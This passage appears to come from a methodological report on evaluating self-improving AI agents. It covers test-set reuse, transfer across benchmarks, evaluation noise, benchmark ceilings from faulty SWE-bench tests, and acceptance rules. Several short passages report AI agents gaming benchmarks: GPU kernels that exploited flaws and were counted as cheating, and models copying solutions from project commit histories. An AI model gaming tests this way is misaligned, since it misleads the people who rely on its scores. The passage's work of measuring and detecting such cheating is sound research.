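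Two of the simplified versions give a better indication of what reuse adds. Both build seven versions of the agent and keep one. The final agent solved 83.3% of the Pro tasks when a language model chose by reading the code, and 91.7%, or five more tasks, when the choice depended on results from 30 Pro tasks. The average over the two other benchmarks was 66.0% for both. Using results therefore raised the score only on the benchmark used in the search, as overfitting would. With one run of each, a difference of five tasks could also be luck. If the difference is real, reuse added about 8 points on Pro, and most of the gain had other causes.

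The same comparison casts doubt on the idea that ELITE transfers better because it ignores outcomes. Choosing a version without outcomes did no better on Verified and Polyglot than choosing one with them. The full system, which combines several versions, averaged 71.3%, so the benefit may come from combining mechanisms.

ELITE's lead on both transfer benchmarks is fairly consistent between runs. On each, its worst run beat the best of the six DGM and HGM runs. If all nine runs were equally good, that would happen on a given benchmark one time in 84. But every run faced the same 50 tasks, so repeating the search did not reduce the error from the choice of tasks. ELITE's average lead over DGM is five tasks on Verified and just over three on Polyglot.

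The small transfer sets also make DGM's result less precise than it looks. Its changes of −0.7 and −1.3 points are each smaller than the effect of a single task on the score. If the starting agent ran once on each set and evaluation noise was typical, the 95% interval for DGM's average change on the 100 transfer tasks runs from about −9 to +7 points. That rules out a gain close to the 26.7 points on Pro, but it doesn't rule out a moderate gain or show that DGM made the agent worse.

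With Qwen-3.7-Plus as the base model, some of the gains transferred to Verified and Polyglot, the two transfer sets. HGM gained 15.0 points on Pro, 6.0 on Verified and 8.0 on Polyglot. DGM gained 16.7, 6.0 and 0 points on the same three benchmarks, and ELITE gained 12.3, 8.7 and 11.3. DGM and HGM were each run once, and ELITE led HGM by less than two tasks on each transfer set.

ELITE's designers may also have used these benchmarks more than the system did. They tested three, five, seven and nine proposals per generation, and their default of seven has the highest average score. Choosing the default from these scores would be a mild form of test-set reuse, although the scores for seven and nine differ by only half a point.

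### Is evolving the scaffold better than trying again?

A self-improvement run also attempts the same tasks many times. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether the same amount of computing would achieve more if the agent simply tried each task several times. They used the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark for command-line agents, and allowed every method five attempts per task. In the simplest method, the agent makes five separate attempts. In another, it learns from each attempt before making the next. For self-improvement, they used Agentic Harness Engineering, an existing system that rewrites one scaffold for all tasks, and disabled its ability to look up scaffolds that other people had already tuned for the benchmark. They also tried rewriting the scaffold separately for each task.

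The table shows averages over three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the middle column, the agent had no access to the tests and had to submit one answer. In the last column, it had the test results, and a task counts as solved if any of its five attempts succeeded.

| Method | No tests, one answer submitted | Tests available, any success in five |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
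| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold rewritten for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| A scaffold rewritten for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

A single attempt with the starting scaffold solved 68.2% in the first setting and 67.6% in the second. Rewriting a shared scaffold came last in both columns. Reporting only its rise from 67.6% to 79.0% would credit the new scaffold with a gain that repeated attempts also produce. A single attempt with the rewritten scaffold solved 69.7%, which is 2.1 points above the starting scaffold, or about one standard error with typical noise.

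The comparison isn't entirely fair to self-improvement. The five attempts have to be repeated on every new task, and picking the successful one requires tests that a programmer with a new bug may not have. Developers can keep reusing a better scaffold without repeating the search. That advantage exists only if the scaffold works on new tasks. To test this, the researchers rewrote the scaffold using 45 tasks, chose the best version on another ten and tested it on the remaining 34.

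| Model | Starting scaffold | Rewritten scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the method overfits severely, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that it achieved little. The single-attempt gain was only 2.1 points even on the tasks used for the search, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks. With 34 test tasks and two runs per model, the 95% interval for the average change also extends about 7 points in each direction. In addition, the best version was chosen using only ten tasks.

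They suggest that a better scaffold can add little on Terminal-Bench, because a shell and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks the models can solve. They therefore turned to long games, where an agent has to work out unfamiliar rules and gets frequent feedback, and there rewriting the scaffold did beat keeping it fixed. They used the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that scores how efficiently an agent completes each level compared with people, and gave each agent 2,000 actions. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold and 77.5 when it could rewrite its memory, tools and skills as it played. GPT-5.6 Terra went from 21.1 to 38.2. For Claude, rewriting the scaffold gave a better score in 19 games and a worse one in four, so a few lucky games don't explain the gain.

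The gains were smaller on five simulation and strategy games from another benchmark, EdgeBench. Over 12 hours of play, Claude averaged 54.7 with a changing scaffold and 48.3 with a fixed one, while GPT-5.4 averaged 49.8 and 45.9. In all these games, the agent rewrote its scaffold for the game it was playing. The results are good evidence that agents can adapt usefully to a difficult task, but they don't show whether the resulting scaffold would help with another task.

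### DGM on other benchmarks, models and languages

DGM's own transfer tests are more encouraging than its results in the ELITE comparison. In the strongest test, the best agent from the SWE-bench search solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent and 30.7% for the agent that DGM evolved on Polyglot itself. Searching on a different benchmark therefore gave nearly 90% of the gain that searching on Polyglot did. The 14.7-point gain is more than four times the typical noise in such a difference, and the private tests from SWE-bench couldn't have given the agent any answers to Polyglot.

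Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The best agent from the Polyglot search solved 24.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. That is a difference of nine tasks out of 200, or between one and two standard deviations of typical noise. Polyglot tasks mostly require a program in a single file, so searching on them may do little to improve an agent's ability to navigate a large project.

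Tests with other base models answer a different question. As told earlier, the best SWE-bench agent kept a large advantage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller one with o3-mini. But those tests used the same 200 tasks as the search, so an agent that had overfitted to the tasks could have passed them too. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the gains nearly vanished:

| Base model | Starting agent | Best agent from the Polyglot search |
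|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, used in the search | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The gains with the two Claude models are about three tasks out of 225, well within the noise. Zhang and colleagues cite them as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the table suggests otherwise. Both Claude models did better with the simple starting agent than o3-mini did with the evolved one. The search may have fixed a problem that o3-mini had and the Claude models didn't, such as trouble using the basic editing tool. In that case the agent would have adapted more to its base model than to its tasks, and testing it on held-out tasks with the same base model wouldn't reveal this.

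In another test, DGM searched using only the Python tasks in Polyglot. The resulting agent still did far better than the starting agent in languages the search hadn't used. Compared with an agent produced by searching on all the languages, it was slightly better at Python and worse at the others. So the search tailored the agent to Python somewhat, but most of the improvements it found also helped in other languages.

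These results contradict the ELITE comparison less than they seem to. The original DGM run began with an agent that solved 20% of SWE-bench tasks, and an early fix to a crude editing tool helps on almost any task. Ren and colleagues' starting agent already solved 64% of both transfer sets, so the easy general improvements may already have been made. A more direct test of the original run would compare its first and best agents on the 300 SWE-bench Verified tasks that DGM never used, which would cost about $3,500 at the paper's prices.

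### A research agent on four external benchmarks

The broadest test of transfer comes from Weco AI, a company that sells an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², which rewrites an agent that does machine-learning research. The agent tries to improve code against a measurable target within a fixed budget, for example by training a more accurate model. In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the agent's score on the search tasks rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

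Several features of the design discourage overfitting. The search tasks cover machine learning, optimisation puzzles and the design of AI agents. AIDE² runs each task several times, averages the results and grades the agent on data that the agent can't see while it works. But AIDE² uses these hidden scores to choose which rewrites to keep, so the researchers also tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search never used. The table compares the starting agent, the final agent and Weco's own production agent, which its engineers developed over two years. The ± figures are standard errors.

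| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

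The final agent beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. On the first three, its lead was between three and eight standard errors. Its lead over the production agent is clear only on ALE-Bench, where the production agent did no better than the starting one.

The tasks in the first three benchmarks are new but resemble the search tasks. The search included no weather forecasting, but WeatherBench 2 contributed only one task, with three runs per agent. The final agent and the agent from step 47 of the search each found a good solution in all three runs. The starting agent and the production agent each did so in at most one run. Six successes out of six against at most two out of six would happen by chance about 3% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence from a very small experiment.

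The gains may have transferred partly because the final agent used shorter prompts, which would help with almost any long task. The starting agent put the full history of its work into every prompt, so its prompts kept growing. The final agent used a short summary instead, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times smaller by the end of a run and left more of the budget for experiments. Because the starting agent had such an obvious weakness, the gain might have been smaller if the search had started from a better agent.

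Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the agents exploited flaws in a benchmark, on a kind of task the search had never used. They asked each agent to speed up small programs for graphics processors, then put the results into real training code. They counted a result as cheating if the program crashed there or kept less than half its speedup. The cheating rate fell from 21 of 38 cases (55%) for the starting agent to 12 of 38 (32%) for the final one. With so few cases, the size of the fall is uncertain, but there is no sign that higher scores came from more cheating.

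The improved scaffold also worked with stronger base models. It raised the scores of all three models tested on ALE-Bench. The gains on MLE-Bench were smaller, and there was no clear gain with Fable 5. All the external tests used agents from one search run. Two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites, but the researchers didn't test those agents on the external benchmarks. The results are strong evidence that this agent improved in general, but much weaker evidence that the method usually produces such agents.

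### Why reuse did little harm on ImageNet and Kaggle

Machine-learning researchers worried about test-set reuse long before self-improving agents existed, and two large studies found less harm than many expected. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image-recognition models, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and models that had gained on the old test set gained at least as much on the new one. If reuse had caused the fall, the newest models should have lost the most. It is more likely that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

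In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Contestants could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, but the final ranking depended on another part that was used only once. The two sets of scores usually agreed closely, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

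Reuse is more dangerous in self-improvement runs than in these cases. The original ImageNet test had 50,000 images. By the formula at the start of this section, a search gains almost 30 times as much from reusing 60 tasks as from reusing 50,000. Kaggle contestants learned only a score from each submission, whereas o1 reads the failed attempt and the private tests. AIDE² is closer to the Kaggle setting because it averages repeated runs and hides the grading data from the agent at work. Its gains also transferred best.

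The ImageNet study also shows why a lower score on new tasks doesn't prove overfitting. The new tasks may be harder, so researchers should also test the starting agent on them and compare the gains on the old and new tasks. On ImageNet, the gains carried over in full. In DGM's Polyglot results, about 40% of the gain probably disappeared outside the 50 search tasks, because of lucky scores, overfitting to those tasks, or both.

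## Has a flat curve stopped improving, hit a ceiling or been hidden by noise?

Self-improvement curves often rise quickly and then level off. The agent's true ability may have stopped rising, which is a plateau. The agent may instead have hit a ceiling, where it could still be getting better but the benchmark has no tasks left that would show it. Or noise may be hiding the improvement, because an agent can improve too slowly for a few scores on 60 or 200 tasks to reveal. The curve's shape can't show which explanation is right, because the best score so far also climbs and then flattens as more agents of equal ability are tested.

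A ceiling can occur either because the remaining tasks are faulty, so that even a correct solution fails, or because the base model can't solve them with any scaffold. The table shows the result to expect under each explanation when researchers compare an agent from the start of the flat stretch with one from its end.

| Test | Plateau | Ceiling from faulty tasks | Ceiling from the base model | Growth hidden by noise |
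|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score both agents many more times on the same tasks | No difference | Little or no difference | Little or no difference | Later agent ahead |
| Score both on new tasks of the same kind | No difference | Little difference, if as many are faulty | Little or no difference | Later agent ahead, given enough tasks |
| Score both on harder tasks with sound tests | No difference | Later agent ahead | Both do badly | Later agent ahead, given enough tasks |
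| Give both a stronger base model | Both rise equally | Both stay near the old score | Both rise, and the later one may pull ahead | Both rise, with the later one ahead |

Repeated scoring is the natural first test because it is the only one that needs neither new tasks nor a new model. A plateau and a base-model ceiling are the hardest to tell apart because they differ clearly only in the last row. More than one explanation can also apply at once, for example when an agent improves slowly near a ceiling.

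### How much growth can noise hide?

Suppose that a researcher scores DGM's leading agents from iterations 60 and 80 once each on 200 tasks. With typical evaluation noise of 2.4 points per score (2.37 before rounding), the smallest true change that this comparison would detect with 80% power is

2.8 × √2 × 2.37 = 9.4 points

DGM gained 30 points in 80 iterations, or 7.5 points per 20 iterations on average. If it had kept up that pace to the end, the comparison would have shown a statistically significant rise only 61% of the time. Shorter stretches are worse:

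| Iterations between the two agents | True gain at DGM's average pace | Chance of a significant rise, one run each | Chance with three runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.9 points | 8% | 16% |
| 10 | 3.8 points | 20% | 49% |
| 20 | 7.5 points | 61% | 97% |
| 40 | 15.0 points | 99% | Over 99% |

Reporting a confidence interval is more informative than calling a curve "flat". If the later agent scored one point higher, the 95% interval for the true change would run from about −6 to +8 points, which includes both no growth and growth at the average pace. If the two scores were equal, the upper end of the interval would be 6.6 points, which narrowly excludes the average pace but still allows growth at half that pace.

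Selection makes growth harder to see on a best-so-far curve. Suppose the record at iteration 60 is 4.5 points too high because its holder was lucky. A new agent that is truly 3 points better than the record holder would set a record only about one time in four. Several such agents could enter the archive while the curve stayed flat. Scoring the record holder again removes this obstacle.

Two fresh runs of each agent would be enough to detect growth of 7.5 points in most cases, at a cost of about $4,700 at DGM's prices. To establish a plateau, a researcher would need about 23 runs of each agent, which would cost about $54,000, more than twice as much as the original search. That many runs would give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of 2 points if the true change were zero. The result would show only that this search run had stopped improving on these tasks. Zhang and colleagues leave open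 whether a longer DGM run would have kept improving.

The same caution applies to any comparison that finds no difference. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) had two Claude models revise their own fixes to 55 programming tasks over four rounds, with three types of feedback between rounds. The type of feedback had no detectable effect, but the test had only 11% power, and reaching 80% would have taken seven to nine times as many tasks. They therefore call the experiment underpowered and don't conclude that feedback makes no difference.

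### Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified for DGM because they believed all its tasks were solvable. OpenAI had created it in 2024 by having three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems and keeping the 500 that passed. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that the review missed many faults.

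OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve 138 of the tasks in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each of these, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task asked for support for Python type hints in a diagram tool, but its tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentioned. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked features missing from the description. The remaining seven had other problems.

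If no agent could pass any of the 82 faulty tasks, the ceiling would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, which looks like a slowdown, but most of the tasks still unsolved may have been faulty. The leaderboard comparison by Liu, Liu and colleagues is consistent with this explanation, because its top two entries together solved 414 tasks.

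The ceiling isn't the same for every model, however. The tasks come from public software projects, so models may have seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce parts of some solutions or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django. If those 31 tasks are among the 82, the ceiling for GPT-5.2 was about 90%, partly thanks to memory. OpenAI's other reason for no longer reporting SWE-bench Verified scores was that further gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training.

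DGM's best score of 50.0% is far below any of these ceilings, so faulty tests can't explain a flat stretch near the end of its curve. A ceiling set by the base model is more plausible. OpenHands scored about the same as DGM's best agent with the same base model, and DGM's best scaffold scored higher with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But similar scores from two scaffolds are only weak evidence of a shared limit, because two designs that could both still be improved might happen to score about the same.

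### Faults in the scorer and in SWE-bench Pro

A scoring program can itself create a ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues wrote a scorer for SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench, to measure progress after every round. Before using it, they ran it on known-correct solutions to 50 tasks, and it rejected 23 of them, so no agent could have been expected to score much above 54%, however good its code was. The researchers traced the failures to five causes, fixed the two that affected several tasks, and assembled a new set of 55 tasks.

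Anyone who runs a self-improvement experiment can easily do this check before the first iteration, but it can't reveal most of the faults that OpenAI's audit found. For example, the known-correct solution to the type-hint task passes because it includes a function with the name the tests require. To find that fault, a reviewer has to compare the tests with the description and consider other valid solutions.

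OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed those and confirmed that 200 were broken, while engineers counted 249 broken tasks in a separate review. OpenAI then withdrew its recommendation.

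The ceiling here is above 70%, even though roughly 30% of the tasks are broken. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete solutions. This was the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. In other cases a model may guess the missing requirement or find the answer elsewhere. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Identifying faulty tasks therefore shows where to look, but the ceiling has to be worked out from what agents can actually pass.

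### Estimating a ceiling from repeated attempts

An archive already contains useful evidence about the ceiling. If 40 agents have each attempted the same 60 tasks, each task has 40 results, and the tasks that no agent solved are the natural candidates for being out of reach. A few failures prove little, however. If an agent's chance of solving a task is p, it fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest chance of success that is still reasonably consistent with k failures and no success:

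| Attempts, all failed | Chance of success could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 64 | 5% |

Pass@k coverage, the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, gives a rough estimate of the room for improvement. DeepSWE-preview's coverage with five attempts was over 18 points above its single-attempt score, so a scaffold that made the agent more reliable could raise its score by about that much without solving any new kind of task. Coverage keeps growing as k increases, so coverage at any given k is a lower bound on the highest score the model could reach.

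Attempts by related agents aren't independent, because the agents tend to share weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues compared 30 sets of attempts, from two Claude models with three types of feedback and five runs of each combination. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 failed, and most of the 30 failed 23 of the 55 tasks. When every agent in an archive fails a task, they may all be missing just one tool.

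They propose, but did not run, an experiment to help distinguish a plateau from a base-model ceiling. The base model would stay the same while the scaffold became more capable in four steps: no tools, running tests, searching code, and writing tools that it keeps for later rounds. Every scaffold would attempt the same tasks in every round, including those already solved. If coverage levelled off with one scaffold and rose with the next, the first limit came from the scaffold, not the model. If coverage stayed the same at every step, these scaffolds did not enable the model to solve more of the tasks.

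### Equal gains in ability look smaller near a ceiling

No percentage can rise forever. At DGM's average pace, its score would pass 100% soon after iteration 213, so the curve would have to bend even if the agent kept improving. A common way to adjust for this is to convert the score to log-odds:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the score as a fraction. In simple models of testing, the log-odds of solving a task equal the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. A fixed gain in ability then adds the same amount to the log-odds at any level. For a benchmark with tasks of mixed difficulty, this is only approximately true of the total score.

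The table shows how a gain of 0.5 in log-odds changes four starting scores. The last column shows how many runs of each agent on 200 tasks are needed to detect the gain with 80% power, using the rule that evaluation noise is about 71% of the binomial standard error.

| Score before | Score after | Gain | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 points | 1 |
| 80% | 86.8% | 6.8 points | 2 |
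| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 points | 3 |
| 95% | 96.9% | 1.9 points | 6 |

The noise also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the gain. If faulty tasks lower the ceiling to 84%, gains start to shrink at lower scores, and the 1 in the formula should be 0.84. Changing the scale corrects for the shrinking gains only if the assumed ceiling is about right.

Gains can shrink for more ordinary reasons too. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had models revise their fixes, the stronger model's best score so far rose by an average of 15.6 points, then 6.8, then 2.9 in successive rounds. Part of this decline came from the way gains were measured, since tasks the model had already solved could add nothing and the remaining ones were harder. The researchers also found that in 9,395 work sessions from before AI tools, human programmers' changes to the code became smaller over a session, much as they do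 in AI-assisted work, so the pattern doesn't point to a limit specific to AI.

### ELITE's ten generations

ELITE's curve is unusually easy to interpret because Ren and colleagues scored its agents only after the search had ended, so no agent survived because of a lucky score. Of the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks, the starting agent solved 36 (60.0%), the agent after the first accepted change solved 49 (81.7%), and the final agent solved 52 (86.7%). Four more accepted changes led from 49 to 52, and two of them lowered the score.

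Some of the flat stretches occur simply because the agent did not change. ELITE accepted new agents only in generations 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. In generations 1, 3 and 7 it failed to produce a usable set of proposals, and in generations 8 and 10 the new agent failed the final checks. The checks before merging also rejected seven proposed versions, six of them by mistake. Frequent failures in the search process can make it look as if there are no improvements left to find.

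The rise after the first change is small enough to be noise. By the 71% rule, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so the 95% interval for the 5.0-point gain runs from about −4 to +14 points. The noise may be lower, since complete runs with this model ended within a task or two of each other. Still, the data are consistent with both no improvement after generation 2 and a further gain almost two thirds as large as the first.

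A ceiling could also have made the later gain look smaller. The table gives the gains in log-odds under three assumptions about how many of the 60 tasks are solvable.

| Assumed ceiling | Gain from the first accepted change | Gain from the next four together |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks | 1.09 | 0.38 |
| 55 tasks | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| 53 tasks | 1.76 | 1.45 |

The slowdown was probably real, at least in part. Progress would hardly have slowed if the ceiling were 53 tasks, but one HGM run solved 54 and one simplified version of ELITE solved 55, both with the same base model. With a ceiling of 55 or more, the measured gain from the first change is at least about twice that of the other four combined. ELITE's smaller gains on the two transfer benchmarks, where it had plenty of room to improve, also suggest a real slowdown.

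Several methods finished between 85% and 92% on these tasks. They may have hit a ceiling, but if this set of 60 tasks is typical, broken tasks alone don't explain where the runs stopped. OpenAI's estimate would suggest that about 18 of the 60 are broken. All nine complete runs of DGM, HGM and ELITE with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved between 51 and 54 tasks, so the agents must have passed at least nine broken ones.

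Results with other base models are mixed. Ren and colleagues also ran ELITE with Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, starting from an established scaffold called mini-swe-agent. The score rose from 43 tasks to 44 after one accepted change, 48 after three and 50 after six. This is no higher than the DeepSeek run ended, as we would expect if faulty tasks limited the score. But the curve didn't flatten after an early jump, and it may still have been rising at the end. This difference also suggests that the jump in the DeepSeek run came from fixing a weak starting scaffold.

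With Qwen-3.7-Plus, the three methods again finished close together, but they solved only 27 to 30 tasks. Faulty tests can't explain this, because other models solved over 20 more of the same tasks. Similar scores across methods may therefore come from a shared base model and starting agent just as easily as from a benchmark with no solvable tasks left.

The recorded results of the nine DeepSeek runs could help settle the question without new runs. If all nine final agents failed the same five or six tasks, those tasks may set a ceiling, and an engineer could check their tests in a day or so. If each agent failed different tasks, the tasks are solvable but the agents are unreliable.

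### Four forecasts from one short curve

Suppose the leading agent in a search run scores 20.0%, 30.5%, 37.0%, 45.0% and 50.0% on 200 tasks at iterations 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. These figures are invented, but the first and last match DGM's. The table shows four curves fitted to the scores by least squares, where t is the number of iterations divided by 20.

| Curve | Formula | Largest miss | Forecast for iteration 160 |
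|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 21.6 + 7.45t | 1.6 points | 81% |
| Power law | 20.0 + 10.3 × t^0.78 | 0.8 points | 72% |
| Saturating, ceiling fitted | 77.1 − 56.9 × 0.83^t | 0.9 points | 64% |
| Saturating, ceiling set at 60% | 60 − 40.5 × 0.725^t | 1.7 points | 57% |

All four curves miss the scores by less than the noise in a single score, so there is no good reason to reject any of them. Yet their forecasts differ by 24 points. On the straight line, progress stays steady. On the power law, it slows but never stops. On the last curve, the system has already made three quarters of its total gain. The fitted ceiling is 77%, but a ceiling of 60% fits nearly as well, so the fitted value is not good evidence of the system's actual limit.

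More evaluation runs would reduce the noise, but it would take many to separate the best three curves, because the curves are so close together up to iteration 80. Extending the search to iteration 160 would be more useful, because the curves are 7 to 9 points apart there. Even then, a second search run could turn out differently.

Claims of acceleration face an even higher bar. A simple test compares the gain in the second half of a run with the gain in the first:

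acceleration = (score at 80 − score at 40) − (score at 40 − score at 0)

The difference between the two gains counts the middle score twice, so its standard deviation is √6 × 2.37 = 5.8 points. The true difference must be about 16 points to be detected with 80% power. If the agent gained 15 points in the first 40 iterations, it would have to gain about 31, roughly twice as many, in the next 40. A smaller change in pace, in either direction, would often go unnoticed.

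### Measuring with more headroom

One way to avoid ceilings is to choose tasks that today's agents are far from completing. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe such a benchmark from the company Scale AI. Its 45 tasks cover ten areas of AI research, such as choosing training data and making models run faster. An agent receives a working baseline and up to 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor to improve it. The score is the share of the remaining gap that the agent closes on a hidden test:

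share of gap closed = (agent's score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

If the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent reaches 74%, the agent has closed 63 of the 89 available percentage points, or 71% of the gap. An attempt that ends below the baseline gets a negative score.

GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on the tasks about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Scores on the benchmark therefore have much more room to rise than scores on SWE-bench Verified. Its designers also reject tasks that leave no room for improvement, rerun each baseline to measure how much its score varies, and have agents try to cheat the grader before a task goes live.

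This method still requires knowing the ceiling. Its best possible score is theoretical, such as 100% accuracy or zero error, and Yi and Gosai note that it isn't always achievable. A curve could flatten after closing 60% of the gap because no better score is achievable. By the same formula, ELITE would have closed 67% of its gap on SWE-bench Pro if all 60 tasks are solvable, and 84% if only 55 are.

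Small differences between models are also uncertain. Each model attempts every task three times, which reduces evaluation noise, but there are only 45 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, their average difference would have a standard error of 3 points. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.3-point lead over Fable 5.2 would then be smaller than the standard error, and so only weak evidence that Astra is better.

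METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, has had to replace its tasks for similar reasons. It measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) noted in a progress report that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model solves nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few failures on the longest ones, so one or two more successes can change it a lot.

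Longer tasks can reveal progress that would have looked like a plateau on shorter ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the original ones, and that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities in AI research and development were improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

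METR also added open-ended work that no automatic test can score. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Such tasks leave plenty of room to show improvement, but they depend on human judgement, which is slower and can add noise when graders disagree. If every answer fails, the measure also has a floor, which hides early progress.

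The scale used to measure progress can change the shape of a curve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system whose ability rose steadily would seem to improve faster while its horizon was in that range, then slow down.

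Some errors affect a trend less than a level because they shift every point by a similar factor. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates of a change in pace are less certain than the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The whole interval is above 1, which supports the claim that progress sped up, but the size of the speedup remains uncertain.

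## Can a system tell real improvements from lucky ones while it runs?

Every self-improving system has an acceptance rule, the test that a modified agent must pass before it replaces or joins earlier versions. DGM's rule is loose: it keeps any modified agent that can still edit code. Many other systems use a greedy rule, which replaces an agent whenever its modified version scores higher. Researchers can correct a lucky final score after the search ends, but a bad acceptance is harder to undo because it changes what the search tries next.

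### A useless edit on 20 or 60 tasks

Suppose that an edit has no effect, and that parent and child each attempt the same tasks once. With typical evaluation noise, two runs of one agent disagree on about 22.5% of tasks. Each disagreement is equally likely to favour either version, so

chance of accepting a useless edit = (1 − chance of a tie) / 2

On 20 tasks the two versions tie 19% of the time, and the greedy rule accepts the edit 40% of the time. On 60 tasks ties are rarer, so the rule accepts it 45% of the time. More tasks help only with edits that do have an effect:

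| Tasks | Accepts an edit that costs 3 points | Accepts a useless edit | Accepts an edit that adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 40% | 52% |
| 60 | 27% | 45% | 64% |
| 200 | 17% | 47% | 79% |
| 500 | 7% | 48% | 91% |

Over ten rounds of useless edits, the greedy rule would accept four on average with 20 tasks and four or five with 60. The chance that it accepts at least one is over 99% in both cases. If the system compares each child with the parent's recorded score instead of running the parent again, it accepts only about two, because after a lucky result the next child has a higher score to beat. But the higher score also makes the system reject real improvements.

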